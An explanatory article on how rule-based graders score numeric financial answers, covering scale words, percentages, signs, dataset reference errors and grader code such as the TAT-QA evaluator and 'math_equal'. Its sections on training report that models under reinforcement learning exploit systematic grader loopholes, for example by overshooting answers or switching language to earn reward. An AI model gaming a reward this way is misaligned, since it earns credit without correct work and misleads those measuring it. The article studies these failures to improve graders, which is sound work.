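# Units, scale, sign and percentages in the automatic grading of numeric financial answers

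## How a numeric grader turns a financial answer into a reward

An automatic grader for numeric financial answers is a program that checks whether a language model's answer to a question about a company's accounts is correct. It compares the model's number with the *reference answer*, a value stored for each question that the program treats as correct. Developers use these graders in benchmarks to count how many questions a model gets right. They also use them in training, where each result becomes a reward and the model is adjusted to earn more of it.

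Comparing two numbers sounds like the easy part. With company accounts it often isn't, because people write the same quantity in many ways, all of them correct. Here is the statement of an invented company:

| In thousands of dollars | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,236 | 4,812 |
| Net result | (1,284) | (1,150) |

The parentheses mean the number is negative, so the company lost $1,284,000 in 2024. A model asked for 2024 revenue can copy the cell and write 5,236. It can also write $5,236 thousand, $5.236 million, $5,236,000 or $0.005236 billion, which is unusual but correct. Without the words and symbols, the largest of these numbers is a billion times the smallest. The model can also round the answer to $5.24 million or $5.2 million.

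Revenue growth is 424 divided by 4,812, or about 0.088113. A model can give that as 8.81%, 8.8%, 0.0881 or 881 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and a bare 8.81 is also acceptable if the question asked for a percentage. The net loss can appear as (1,284), -1,284, -$1.284 million or "a net loss of $1,284 thousand", where the word "loss" replaces the minus sign.

### From text to verdict

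A *rule-based grader* handles this variety with fixed rules and no second model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes the usual design, which extracts the final answer, normalises it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. For financial numbers, it helps to treat parsing as a separate step, for a total of four.

Suppose the reference answer for revenue growth is 0.08811 and the model replies, "Revenue rose from $4,812 thousand to $5,236 thousand, an increase of 8.81%."

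1. *Extract.* The grader has to find the piece of text to score, and the sentence holds three numbers. A common rule takes the last one, which works here. Had the sentence ended "an increase of 8.81% over 2023", the same rule would have picked the year. Many training set-ups avoid this by telling the model to put its final answer in a marked box.
2. *Parse.* The grader turns the characters "8.81%" into the number 8.81 and keeps a note of the percent sign. Commas, currency signs and parentheses all need a rule. Python's ordinary text-to-number conversion fails on "5,236" because of the comma, so programmers strip punctuation first, and a careless strip turns (1,284) into a profit.
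3. *Normalise.* The grader brings both numbers to a common form. Here it divides 8.81 by 100 and gets 0.0881.
4. *Compare.* The two values differ by 0.00001, about 0.01% of the reference answer. A rule that demands equality fails the model. A *relative tolerance* of 1%, meaning an allowed error of one hundredth of the reference answer, passes it.

The last two steps fix the *accepted set*, which is every value the rule counts as matching the reference answer. For a reference of 5,236 thousand dollars and a relative tolerance of 1%, the accepted set is every number from 5,183.64 to 5,288.36. A model that swaps two digits and answers 5,263 is within that range, so it receives a *false reward*, or credit for a wrong answer. If a model answers "$5.236 million" and the parser ignores the word "million", the grader compares 5.236 with 5,236 and gives a *false penalty*, withholding credit from a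 right answer in another form. The research literature calls these errors false positives and false negatives.

On mathematics questions, where most of the measurements come from, rule-based graders err mainly by false penalty. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly when the model's format differed from the reference's. *TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found a built-in false reward, in which a chain of rules accepted any answer off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. If the company's revenue is $5,236,000, that rule rejects 5,237 when the reference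 is in thousands but accepts 5,236,001 when it is in dollars.

The 14% figure can't be applied directly to finance. Scale words, percent signs and parentheses create more ways to write a correct answer that a grader may fail to recognize. The grader's builder may also respond by accepting answers that are off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, which avoids penalizing correct answers but also rewards some wrong ones.

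### Where the reference answers come from

Three public datasets supply many of the questions and reference answers in this field. One of them, *FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), contains 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about pages from S&P 500 companies' earnings reports from 1999 to 2019. For each question, the annotator also marked the supporting sentences and table rows and wrote the calculation as a program of at most five steps. For instance, the relative change in net revenue from 991.1 to 959.2 becomes "subtract(959.2, 991.1), divide(#0, 991.1)", where #0 stands for the result of the first step. Division makes up 45% of all the operations, so ratios and percentages are common in the dataset.

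A FinQA record holds two answers. One is the written answer, in the form a person would give. The other is the executed result, the number that comes out when a computer runs the program. Often they agree up to rounding, or differ only in that the executed result is a decimal where the written answer is a percentage. Some records are less tidy:

| FinQA question, shortened | Written answer | Executed result |
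|---|---|---|
| Growth in net revenue in 2008 (Entergy Louisiana) | -3.2% | -0.03219 |
| Change in net trade receivables, 2015 to 2016 (FIS) | -5% | -0.05315 |
| Change in net revenue, 2007 to 2008 (Entergy Texas) | 0.3% | -0.00317 |
| Interest expense in 2009 (Analog Devices) | 380 | 3.8 |
| Growth in loans held for sale, 2009 to 2010 (Citigroup) | 56.25% | 0.97656 |

In the first two rows, the written answer and the executed result differ in form and rounding. As a decimal, -5% is -0.05, which differs from -0.05315 by 5.9%, so a grader with a 5% tolerance would mark the dataset's written answer wrong when comparing it with the executed result. In the Entergy Texas row, the written answer lacks the executed result's minus sign.

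The last two rows contain mistakes. Analog Devices' filing gives $3.8 million as the change in annual interest expense if a benchmark interest rate moved by one percentage point, so neither stored number answers the question. To calculate a growth rate, the program in the Citigroup record should subtract 1.6 from 2.5 and then divide by 1.6, but it divides by 1.6 twice. The written answer of 56.25% is right for those two figures, but a grader that uses the executed result will reject it and reward 97.66%.

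Anyone who builds a grader on FinQA has to choose which answer field to grade against, and the choice changes which answers count as right. In a few records the written answer is blank, so the grader has to use the other field.

*ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits FinQA programs into single steps, which finance experts phrased as turns in a conversation. The dataset has 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions. One conversation asks for share-based compensation cost in 2010 (18.1), the income tax benefit (-6.3), the sum of both (11.8), the same sum for 2009 (9.4), and finally the change between the two sums (2.4). Later questions depend on earlier ones, so a wrong sign on the tax benefit would also make the 2010 sum and the final change wrong. About 35% of the questions need no arithmetic, only a figure from the report. For those, a grader mostly has to deal with how the model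 writes the number.

The third dataset, *TAT-QA*, comes from the National University of Singapore and partners including Bloomberg. Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) employed about 30 students of finance and related subjects to write its 16,552 questions on tables and nearby paragraphs from 182 financial reports. Each record stores the number separately from its *scale*, the multiplier in which the number is stated. For the question "What is the change in Other in 2019 from 2018?", the record gives the answer as -12.6, the scale as "million" and the derivation as 44.1 - 56.7. The scale can be thousand, million, billion, percent or none, and the dataset's evaluator takes it into account when comparing answers. In this format, the invented company's revenue would be 5,236 with the label "thousand", so the meaning of 5,236 would be clear.

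The model scores in these papers are out of date. The best FinQA system of 2021 scored 65.05%, which its makers later lowered to 61.24% after they found a bug that leaked label information. The best ConvFinQA system of 2022 scored 68.9%, and TAT-QA's own model scored 58.0 out of 100 in 2021. How often human experts agree with the reference answers still matters to anyone building a grader. Chen and colleagues gave 200 FinQA questions to two outside finance professionals, who matched the stored result 91.16% of the time on average and so differed from it on roughly one question in eleven.

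Some of those disagreements will have come from the person's mistakes and some from errors in the dataset. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 answers that had counted as errors on FinQA and attributed 7 of them to a faulty reference answer or question. *FinanceReasoning* (2025), which repaired four public test sets of financial problems, lists wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions among the common faults. It also lists evaluation so relaxed that answers of different precision counted as equivalent, which is the only one of these faults that better matching rules can fix.

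### From verdict to reward

Training a model on a grader's verdicts is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the simplest version, an answer that passes earns 1 and an answer that fails earns 0. *Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, is a widely used way to turn these rewards into changes in the model. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

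The reward is the only part of this procedure that depends on whether an answer is correct. Suppose half of the answers in a group give the company's growth as 8.81% and the other half as 0.0881. If the grader drops the percent sign and compares each number with 0.08811, only the decimals pass, even though every answer is right, and GRPO pushes the model towards decimals. Gupta and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the grader rewards, even when the reward is false.

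A grader error therefore does more harm in training than in a benchmark run. In a benchmark run, the error makes the score wrong but doesn't change the model, and anyone who reads through the failures can correct the score afterwards. In training, the model's answers change in response to the error, so a loophole that affects few answers at first can later affect nearly all of them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this in a controlled experiment. They trained two small open models on sums such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756, where they could always compute the true answer and so track real accuracy alongside the reward. With a correct grader, both models went from about 20% right to about 90%. The researchers then deliberately introduced grading errors. One faulty grader accepted any answer within a relative tolerance of the truth, set at either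 10% or 100%. By about the fiftieth of 500 training steps, almost every answer was earning the reward, right or wrong. The groups no longer contained differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stalled well below the level reached with the correct grader.

In a variation of the experiment, the researchers halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the true answer. This range gave out fewer false rewards at the start, but training ended worse, probably because the models learned to overshoot or undershoot. Checking a grader once may therefore not be enough to trust it throughout training. Both tolerances were very wide, and a financial grader set at 1% would leave a model much less room, but the experiment does not show how much this would reduce the harm.

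The number of grading errors poorly predicts how much they harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the rewards on 40% of the questions were deliberately inverted, yet a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were inverted. Random errors give a model no pattern to learn, but a rule-based grader's errors are systematic. A parser that ignores the word "million" ignores it every time, so a model can learn the error.

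False penalties generally do less harm than false rewards because a model can often avoid them by changing how it writes its answers. When Egashira and colleagues made the grader reject correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and caught up late. When it rejected correct answers in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The loss may last longer outside such controlled tests. In *TinyV*, adding a small second model to restore credit for wrongly rejected answers raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

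If the reference answer is wrong, changing the format of the model's answer does not help. For example, if a grader scores the Citigroup question against 0.97656, a model that answers 56.25% gets no reward, however it formats the number.

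## Thousands, millions and billions

Companies rarely print large amounts in full. They put 5,236 in the cell and state once, elsewhere on the page, that the figures are in thousands. *Form, order, and terminology* (2010), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lets companies give amounts in whole dollars or in multiples. Those that use multiples must say so directly beneath the caption of the statement, at the top of the money columns, or at an appropriate point in the text. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, had the same wording in August 2026.

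Real reports vary as much as the rule permits in how they state scale. *run_tatqa.py*, a script that tests a language model on TAT-QA, includes eight worked examples for the model to imitate. One of the tables has "(In millions)" in a header cell. Another, from the data-centre company NEXTDC, repeats "$'000" above every column. A table of travel revenue has no scale in any cell. The words "(in thousands)" appear at the end of a paragraph, and a second paragraph separates them from the table. In one example, the text gives pre-tax losses of $19,573 and $25,403, with no scale anywhere in the excerpt. The question asks for a percentage change, so the missing scale cancels out.

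The scale doesn't cancel out when the question asks for an amount. If a model copies only the number in the cell, the reader has to guess the scale, even if the number has a dollar sign. The travel table, for example, prints revenue of $111,412,000 as $111,412.

One excerpt can also use two scales for the same quantity. In another of the script's examples, a chip supplier's table is in thousands and shows revenue rising from 2,973,536 to 3,090,325, an increase of 116,789. The paragraph above the table gives the increase as $116.8 million, and both figures are correct.

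Mixed scales can also cause calculation errors. Zhu and colleagues cite a TAT-QA question about the share of a software company's revenue that came from its commercial cloud business. The paragraph gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion, and the table gives total revenue as 125,843, in millions. The right answer is 30.28%. A model that divides the two numbers as printed gets 0.03%, which is too small by a factor of 1,000.

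### How the TAT-QA evaluator handles scale

A model taking the TAT-QA test has to submit a number and a separate scale label, the same format as in the dataset's records. The official evaluator, *tatqa_metric.py*, turns each pair into a single string:

1. It converts the answer text to a number.
2. It rounds that number to two decimals.
3. It multiplies the result by the scale, for example by 1,000,000 for "million".
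4. It writes the product with four decimals.

The reference answer goes through the same steps, and an exact match requires the two strings to be identical after a final text clean-up. The labels don't have to agree, so in principle a model can answer in a different scale from the record's.

In practice this works in one direction only. Another of the questions that Zhu and colleagues print asks how much of the software company's 2018 revenue did not come from devices. The table is in millions, and the answer is 110,360 - 5,134 = 105,226. Here are four ways to submit that amount:

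| Number | Scale label | After rounding | String | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105226 | million | 105226 | 105226000000.0000 | match |
| 105226000 | thousand | 105226000 | 105226000000.0000 | match |
| 105226000000 | none | 105226000000 | 105226000000.0000 | match |
| 105.226 | billion | 105.23 | 105230000000.0000 | no match |

The last answer is the same amount as the others, but it fails because the evaluator rounds before it multiplies, which adds $4 million, or about 0.004%. Under the rule Zhu and colleagues describe in their paper, 105.226 billion is right, because a number earns credit if multiplying it by the scale gives exactly the true value.

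Rounding to two decimals loses more precision when the model answers in a larger scale. It rounds an answer in thousands to the nearest $10, one in millions to the nearest $10,000 and one in billions to the nearest $10 million. Suppose the reference is the invented company's revenue, 5,236 with the label "thousand". If the model submits 5.236 with the label "million", it fails because the evaluator rounds the answer to 5.24, or $5,240,000. If it submits 0.005236 with the label "billion", the evaluator rounds the answer to 0.01, or $10 million, which is nearly twice the true revenue.

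The chip supplier's revenue shows the same problem with real figures. If the reference is 116,789 thousand, the company's own figure of $116.8 million fails, and so does the exact equivalent, 116.789 million.

Rounding the reference can also cause grading errors. If the dataset had stored the invented company's revenue as 5.236 million, the evaluator would treat the reference as $5,240,000. It would then reject the exact answer of 5,236 thousand and accept 5.238 million, which is wrong by $2,000. Storing references in the table's unit is safer for this evaluator because most figures in that unit are whole numbers.

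Rounding after the multiplication would fix the answers in millions and billions, but it would make percentages less precise, because 23.42 percent would become 0.2342 and then 0.23. A better fix is to drop the rounding, convert both values to the same unit and compare them with a relative tolerance.

### The extra candidate for percentages

The evaluator treats "percent" as a scale like the others, with a multiplier of 0.01. This causes problems for models that give a percentage as an unlabelled decimal. If the reference is 23.42 percent, the evaluator converts it to the string 0.2342, but it would round an unlabelled answer of 0.2342 to 0.23 and mark it wrong.

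To prevent this, the evaluator adds a second candidate string whenever the model submits a single number without a label or a percent sign. This candidate skips the rounding to two decimals. The answer scores if either candidate matches:

| Number | Scale label | Candidate strings | Result against 23.42 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.42 | percent | 0.2342 | match |
| 23.42% | none | 0.2342 | match |
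| 0.2342 | none | 0.2300 and 0.2342 | match |
| 0.23 | none | 0.2300 and 0.2300 | no match |
| 23.42 | none | 23.4200 and 23.4200 | no match |

If the question asked for a percentage, the evaluator wrongly penalizes the last row. Most readers would accept a bare 23.42, but the evaluator interprets it as 2,342%. The answer of 0.23 differs from the correct value only in precision, because it is rounded to a whole percent.

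The grader checks the rounded candidate as well as the second one, and the rounded one can cause it to reward wrong answers. For example, a reference of exactly 9 percent becomes 0.0900. If a model answers 0.0881 without a label, the candidates are 0.0900 and 0.0881, and the rounded one matches. The same wrong value submitted as 8.81 with the label "percent" becomes 0.0881 and fails. When the reference is a whole percentage, an unlabelled decimal can therefore be off by up to half a percentage point in either direction and still match, whereas a labelled percentage must be almost exact.

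### Words, lists and zeros

The evaluator reads text with helper functions in a companion file. `is_number` checks whether a piece of text counts as a number, `to_number` converts it, and `scale_to_num` turns a label into a multiplier. Anyone who reuses the evaluator should test how these functions handle "5.236 million" when the label is empty. If `to_number` returns 5,236,000, the answer matches the invented company's revenue, because the conversion comes before the rounding. If `is_number` treats the phrase as ordinary text, the answer fails. The result can therefore depend on whether the model writes "million" in the answer or in the label.

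If "million" appears in both the answer text and the scale label, the evaluator either multiplies by a million twice or, if it treats the answer as text, adds a second "million" to the end. *run_tatqa.py* avoids this by clearing the label when the answer text already contains the same word.

A few other details of the code matter to anyone who adapts it:

- When the answer is a list of figures, the evaluator sorts them and joins them into one string. Python sorts the texts "1,020" and "980" with "1,020" first, but it sorts the numbers 1020 and 980 with 980 first. A model that submits numbers can therefore lose the exact match against a reference stored as text, even though both figures are right.
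- The evaluator gives no credit for an empty prediction, and its test for emptiness also catches the number 0. A correct answer of zero fails if the model submits it as a number and can pass only as text or inside a list. *run_tatqa.py* passes on plain numbers, so a model that correctly computes a change of zero gets no credit.
- The evaluator also reports a separate scale score, which counts how often the model's label equals the record's. The answer 105226000 with the label "thousand" earns an exact match but loses the scale score, which makes that score useful for diagnosis and unsuitable as a reward.

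Storing the number and unit in separate fields can also create errors before the evaluator runs. In one of its modes, *run_tatqa.py* samples 30 programs from the model for each question, then picks the most common number and the most common unit independently. Suppose 13 programs give the invented company's revenue as 5.236 million, 9 give it as 5,236 thousand and 8 wrongly give 5,237 thousand. The most common number is 5.236, with 13 votes, and the most common unit is "thousand", with 17. The script submits 5.236 thousand, or $5,236, although none of the 30 programs gave that answer. Voting on the converted amount would have given 22 votes to $5,236,000.

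### Three policies for a reference in table units

Many datasets have no scale field. FinQA, for instance, stores only a number, usually in the table's unit. A grader for such data needs a policy for answers in other scales. Three policies are common, and they differ most on answers that are wrong by a factor of 1,000. The examples below use the invented company's revenue, stored as 5,236, and apply no tolerance.

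A grader can **require the table's scale**, accepting only "5,236" and "5,236 thousand". This policy wrongly penalizes every other correct form, including $5.236 million and $5,236,000. It also hides one reading failure, because a model that copies the cell without looking for the scale gets full credit. The grader must check any scale word in the answer, since one that compares only the numbers, as FinanceMath's does, would also accept "5,236 million".

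A grader can ignore scale words and accept any answer that equals the reference multiplied by a power of 1,000, such as 0.001, 1 or 1,000,000. For a reference of 5,236, the accepted answers include 0.005236, 5.236, 5,236, 5,236,000 and 5,236,000,000. Every correct answer in thousands, millions or billions passes. But "5,236 million" and "5,236 billion" both pass too, so the grader cannot detect a misread scale.

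**The grader can convert only answers that include a scale word.** It converts these to dollars and compares them with 5,236,000. For any other answer, it assumes the table's unit. The accepted answers are "5,236", "5,236 thousand", "5.236 million" and "0.005236 billion". This policy catches a model that misreads the header and states the wrong scale, but like the strictest policy, it doesn't detect a missing scale, because a bare 5,236 still passes.

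| Answer | Correct? | Table's scale | Any power of 1,000 | Convert if named | TAT-QA evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,236 | scale missing | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 5,236 thousand | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5.236 million | yes | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| $5,236,000 | yes | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| 5,236 million | no | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 5.236 thousand | no | fail | pass | fail | fail |

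The last column assumes that the model submits its scale word as a label. TAT-QA's evaluator is similar to the policy of converting named scales, but it treats a number without a label as whole dollars. It is the only one of the four that detects when a model has left out the scale.

Accepting answers that are off by any power of 1,000 rarely rewards a model for picking the wrong cell, because two different figures in a table seldom have the same digits. The policy suits a test meant only to measure whether the model finds the right row or subtracts correctly. It is a poor choice where the amounts themselves matter, because misstating a company's revenue by a factor of 1,000 is about as serious as a numeric error can be.

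The policy does further harm if the grader applies it to ratios. The answer to the cloud revenue question is 30.28%, and the model that ignored the mixed scales got 0.03028%. The model's answer is 0.001 times the correct one, so the policy accepts it. A grader should at least restrict the policy to amounts of money, though even then it isn't safe for share prices. Zhu and colleagues give an example of a scale error in which their model reported a closing share price of 0.22 as 0.22 million, which this policy would count as correct.

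It is less clear how often models make such errors. Zhu and colleagues classified 100 of their 2021 model's errors and attributed 3 to scale and 84 to wrong or missing evidence. That model chose its scale from five labels. Current models write free text and make far fewer errors of the other kinds, so the share due to scale could be quite different now.

For most graders, converting named scales is the best of the three policies, provided the grader also accepts either 5,236 or 5,236,000 when an answer has no scale word. Without this addition, the policy rejects $5,236,000, as the table shows, although that is a correct and common way to write the answer. The grader can't treat the dollar sign as proof of whole dollars, because companies also print it in tables that are in thousands. The only misreading the addition lets through is when a model calculates 5,236,000 thousand and leaves out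 the word "thousand".

Whether to accept a bare 5,236 depends on the question. If the question asks for revenue in thousands, the answer is complete. If it doesn't mention a unit, the grader can't distinguish a model that interpreted the table correctly from one that only copied a cell. The grader's builder then has to decide whether to risk accepting a copied number or rejecting a correct interpretation.

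### Chinese units

Chinese reports state large amounts in *wan* (万, ten thousand) and *yi* (亿, a hundred million). A question set published by PKU-Wu-Lab includes a question about a company's total assets in 2024, to be answered in *yi* of yuan. The reference answer is stored as 6.79, with no unit. The same amount is 67,900 *wan*, 679 million or 0.679 billion yuan.

None of these numbers differs from 6.79 by a power of 1,000, so a grader that accepts any power of 1,000 would reject all three. It would also accept 6,790, which is 1,000 times too large if the unit is *yi*. Accepting any power of ten would admit the correct forms, but it would also admit 67.9, which has a misplaced decimal point. A grader that allows a factor of 100 for percentages, so that 0.2342 matches 23.42, would accept 679 for 6.79 even if the answer did not specify millions.

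Converting named scales needs only two more multipliers, 10,000 (万) and 100,000,000 (亿). The parser must look for the longest unit first, because 万亿 means a trillion and a program that stops at 万 would return a value too low by a factor of a hundred million. PKU-Wu-Lab's records also include an English translation of the question that gives the unit as "100 million yuan". If a model repeats that phrase after its answer, a grader that extracts the last number in the text will score 100 instead of 6.79. A parser that recognises only the word "million" will convert "6.79 hundred million" to 6.79 million, a hundredth of the right amount.

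## Percentages and decimals

*Module PF*, a personal finance course from Maricopa Community Colleges, explains that *percent* means "per hundred", so 40% and 0.40 are the same number. People switch between the two forms without noticing, but a program given only 40 and 0.40 has two numbers that differ by a factor of 100.

FinQA's executed results are decimals even when the question asks for a percentage, so anyone who grades against them meets this problem. One question asks what percentage of the price Synopsys paid for another company was goodwill and identifiable intangible assets. The annotators' steps add 247,482 and 108,867, divide the sum by 416,956 and end with 85%, but the executed result is 0.85464. For the change in unvested share awards at the toolmaker Snap-on, the steps end with -25.1% and the executed result is -0.25147.

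Nothing in the executed result marks it as a ratio. The program's last operation isn't conclusive either. One program ends with a division because it averages three annual write-offs at American Tower, and its result, 5.36667, is in millions of dollars. A percent sign in FinQA's written answer is a better clue, when that field isn't blank.

A few records break the convention. One question asks for the percent change in an index of Snap-on's shareholder returns from 2015 to 2016. The index rose from 161.15 to 163.63, or 1.54%. The program mistakenly subtracts the 2014 value from the 2016 value and never divides, so the reference answer is 36.86.

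### A prompt that asks for values below 1

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer in decimals. One published set of FinQA prompts requires a raw number without units and includes the line "If the question asks for percentage the value should be less than 1". This works for the Synopsys question and gives 0.85464.

The instruction misleads when a percentage exceeds 100. Sales that rise from $2 million to $5 million grow by 150%, which is 1.5 as a decimal, so a model that follows the instruction will get the answer wrong. The same problem arises with the invented company's 2024 revenue as a percentage of its 2023 revenue, which is 108.81%, or 1.0881. A model restricted to values below 1 might give 0.0881, which is the growth rate rather than the ratio.

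The condition also allows some answers in the wrong form. A fee of 0.85% should become 0.0085, but 0.85 is also below 1. Every negative number is below 1 too, including -25.147.

These prompts also include the annotators' worked steps after the question, so in the Synopsys record "= 85%" appears shortly before the model has to answer 0.85464. An instruction with two examples would be clearer, such as "write 8.81% as 0.0881 and 150% as 1.5".

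### The three-candidate rule

The alternative is to let the model choose and have the grader accept both forms. Many open mathematics graders share a function named `math_equal`, which does this with one line:

`gt_result = [reference / 100, reference, reference * 100]`

The function compares the model's number with each of these three candidates. In most copies, the answer passes if it is within a relative tolerance of 0.0001, or 0.01%, of any of them. A switch named `include_percentage` controls the rule and is on by default.

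Here are the candidates for two figures from the invented company, with growth stored as 0.0881:

| Reference answer | Divided by 100 | Unchanged | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, 0.0881 | 0.000881 | 0.0881 | 8.81 |
| Revenue in thousands, 5,236 | 52.36 | 5,236 | 523,600 |

For growth, the rule works as its name suggests. A model that answers 8.81 instead of 0.0881 has only changed the form, and it passes. The candidate 0.000881 is wrong whether it is read as a decimal, which gives growth of about 0.09%, or as a percentage. The function includes it because it does not detect which convention the dataset follows. If the reference were 8.81, the useful candidate would come from division instead of multiplication.

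For revenue, both extra candidates are wrong. They amount to $52,360 and $523.6 million for a company that took in $5.236 million.

Reading the wrong cell rarely makes an answer exactly 100 times too large or too small, but failing to convert an interest rate to a decimal can. A year's interest at 4% on 5,236 is 209.44. If the model multiplies by 4 instead of 0.04, it gets 20,944, and a rule that allows answers to be off by a factor of 100 accepts it.

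The rule also doesn't help with scale. One FinQA question asks for an amount of credit risk at JPMorgan "in billions", but the table is in millions and the reference answer is 80,481. The correct answer in billions, 80.481, fails because it is a thousandth of the reference. An answer of 804.81 passes, although it is wrong in both units.

But the function is strict about rounding. It rejects the annotators' own answer of 85% when the reference is 0.85464. It even rejects 8.81 if the growth reference has one more digit, 0.08811, because the two differ by slightly more than 0.01% after adjusting for the factor of 100. So a grader with this rule can reject an answer for its last digit and accept another that is wrong by a factor of 100.

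### Where the rule came from and where it runs

Programmers have copied `math_equal` from project to project, usually with a note on where it came from. In AReaL, its open framework for reinforcement learning, inclusionAI attributes most of the logic to the release of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and credits four other projects: CRITIC, OpenAI's PRM800K, Microsoft's ToRA and DeepSeek-Math. A copy that credits only MATH, CRITIC and PRM800K already contains the line with the three candidates, so ToRA and DeepSeek-Math probably didn't introduce it. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had language models check and correct their own output with tools such as a Python interpreter, and uploaded their code in May 2023.

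The percentage rule probably began in finance. An older script for testing OpenAI's Codex model on FinQA calls a comparison function named `finqa_equal` and sets two switches to true. The mathematics function has two switches in the same positions, one for percentages and one for approximate equality. It also has a leftover comment, "number questions", just above the percentage rule, which fits FinQA because some of that dataset's questions have yes or no answers. The worked examples that the script gives the model have answers such as -30.3% and 52.8%, which would not match a decimal reference unless the comparison allowed for the factor of 100.

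The rule solved a real problem on FinQA, although it also applied to dollar amounts there. Mathematics graders apply it to every number, so if the reference answer is 5, they accept both 500 and 0.05.

Several training frameworks have the rule on by default:

- In AReaL's reward code, Ant Group (2025) calls `math_equal` without touching the switch, so the three candidates decide which answers earn a reward. inclusionAI's separate evaluation grader has the same default.
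- ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, part of the training framework Trinity-RFT, builds the same three values under the comment "Allow for percentage conversions". The comparison function takes only the answer and the reference, so it has no switch to turn off.
- NVIDIA's *Equivalence match*, a guide to writing graders for the company's NeMo Gym, takes another approach. Its numeric example compares the answer with the reference alone, using a relative and an absolute tolerance that the programmer sets. A bare 8.81 therefore fails against 0.0881.

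None of these is specifically a finance grader. The risk is that someone building a finance grader will import one of these without checking the default.

### Deleting the percent sign or dividing by 100

Before a grader compares two answers, its parser has to convert a string like "8.81%" to a number. Some parsers delete the "%" and keep 8.81, while others divide by 100 and keep 0.0881.

Ant Group's reward code contains both methods, but only one takes effect. A clean-up step removes the word "percent" and every percent sign from both the model's answer and the reference. A later function would divide by 100 if the text ended with a percent sign, but the clean-up step has already removed them all.

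Deletion throws away the only evidence of which form the model used. Division keeps that evidence, and it is the right conversion as long as the reference is a decimal. The results also depend on whether the three-candidate rule is on. The table shows all four combinations for growth stored as 0.0881, with a question that asks for a percentage:

| Answer | Correct? | Delete sign, one candidate | Divide by 100, one candidate | Delete sign, three candidates | Divide by 100, three candidates |
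|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.81% | yes | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.0881 | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 8.81 | yes | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.0881% | no | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| 881% | no | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.000881 | no | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Deleting the percent sign and comparing with only one candidate is the worst combination. It rejects 8.81%, the most natural way to write the answer, and accepts 0.0881%, which is wrong. Turning off `include_percentage` in Ant Group's code produces this combination, so anyone who does so also has to change the parser.

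Division with one candidate produces no false rewards here, and its only error is rejecting a bare 8.81. Adding the three-candidate rule fixes that error but introduces three false rewards, including one for growth of 881%. The parser has already converted the percentage correctly, and the rule then allows a second conversion that the answer doesn't justify.

A grader that divides percentages by 100 can reject a correct answer if the reference is stored as a percentage without its percent sign. For example, if the reference is 8.81, the answer "8.81%" becomes 0.0881 and no longer matches. Another grader in inclusionAI's project divides the model's answer this way and then requires it to be within 0.001 of the reference, a fixed margin that is loose for small ratios. Such a grader needs either references that are all decimals or a parser that converts both the answer and the reference.

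Parsers can also miss percentages. One that checks only for "%" at the end of the text won't convert "8.81 percent" or "8.81% over 2023". One copy of `math_equal` deletes the percent sign only if the text before it contains just digits and a decimal point. It turns 25.1% into a plain number but leaves -25.1% as text, which then goes to an algebra parser.

### When both readings are plausible

A grader might guess the form from the size of the number, treating values below 1 as decimals and larger ones as percentages. This often works for revenue growth, where 8.81 is likely to mean 8.81% because few companies grow by 881%. It fails near 1, where many financial ratios lie.

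If an investment fund charges 0.85% a year, the fee on $10,000 is $85. With a reference answer of 0.0085, the three-candidate rule accepts 0.000085, 0.0085 and 0.85. A bare 0.85 in a model's answer could stand for 0.85%, which is right, or for 85%, which would make the fee $8,500 a year. The grader can't distinguish between the two.

The Synopsys question has the same problem in reverse. The reference is 0.85464, so "0.85464%" passes under the three-candidate rule however the parser treats the percent sign. That answer puts goodwill and intangibles at less than 1% of the purchase price, when they made up about 85%. A share below 1% is possible in an acquisition, so a check for implausible values wouldn't catch the error.

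Values just above 1 are no easier. A bare 1.5 can mean growth of 1.5% or of 150%, and companies report both.

### Growth rates that failed in all 178 rows

The opposite policy, comparing the two numbers exactly as written, also has a drawback. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, audited a benchmark in which AI agents load raw data into a warehouse and compute new tables from it. One column was to hold "The GNP growth rate of the country" (GNP is gross national product). The agent wrote decimals, such as 0.0441 for Aruba, but the benchmark stored percentages and expected 4.41.

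The agent's formula was right, but each of its 178 non-empty values was exactly 100 times smaller than the stored one, so the column's match rate was 0%. The description gave no unit, and Zanoli and colleagues argue that the word "rate" naturally suggests a decimal. They object that such grading pushes developers to tune their systems to guess formats.

The benchmark's revised evaluation script treats percentages and decimals as equivalent. It is also more tolerant of other differences, such as "true" against 1, missing values and row order. These changes alone raised the number of tables that passed from 46 to 61 out of 203. Across the benchmark, the old script had wrongly rejected 156 of the 660 columns that failed to match, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many of those 156 involved percentages.

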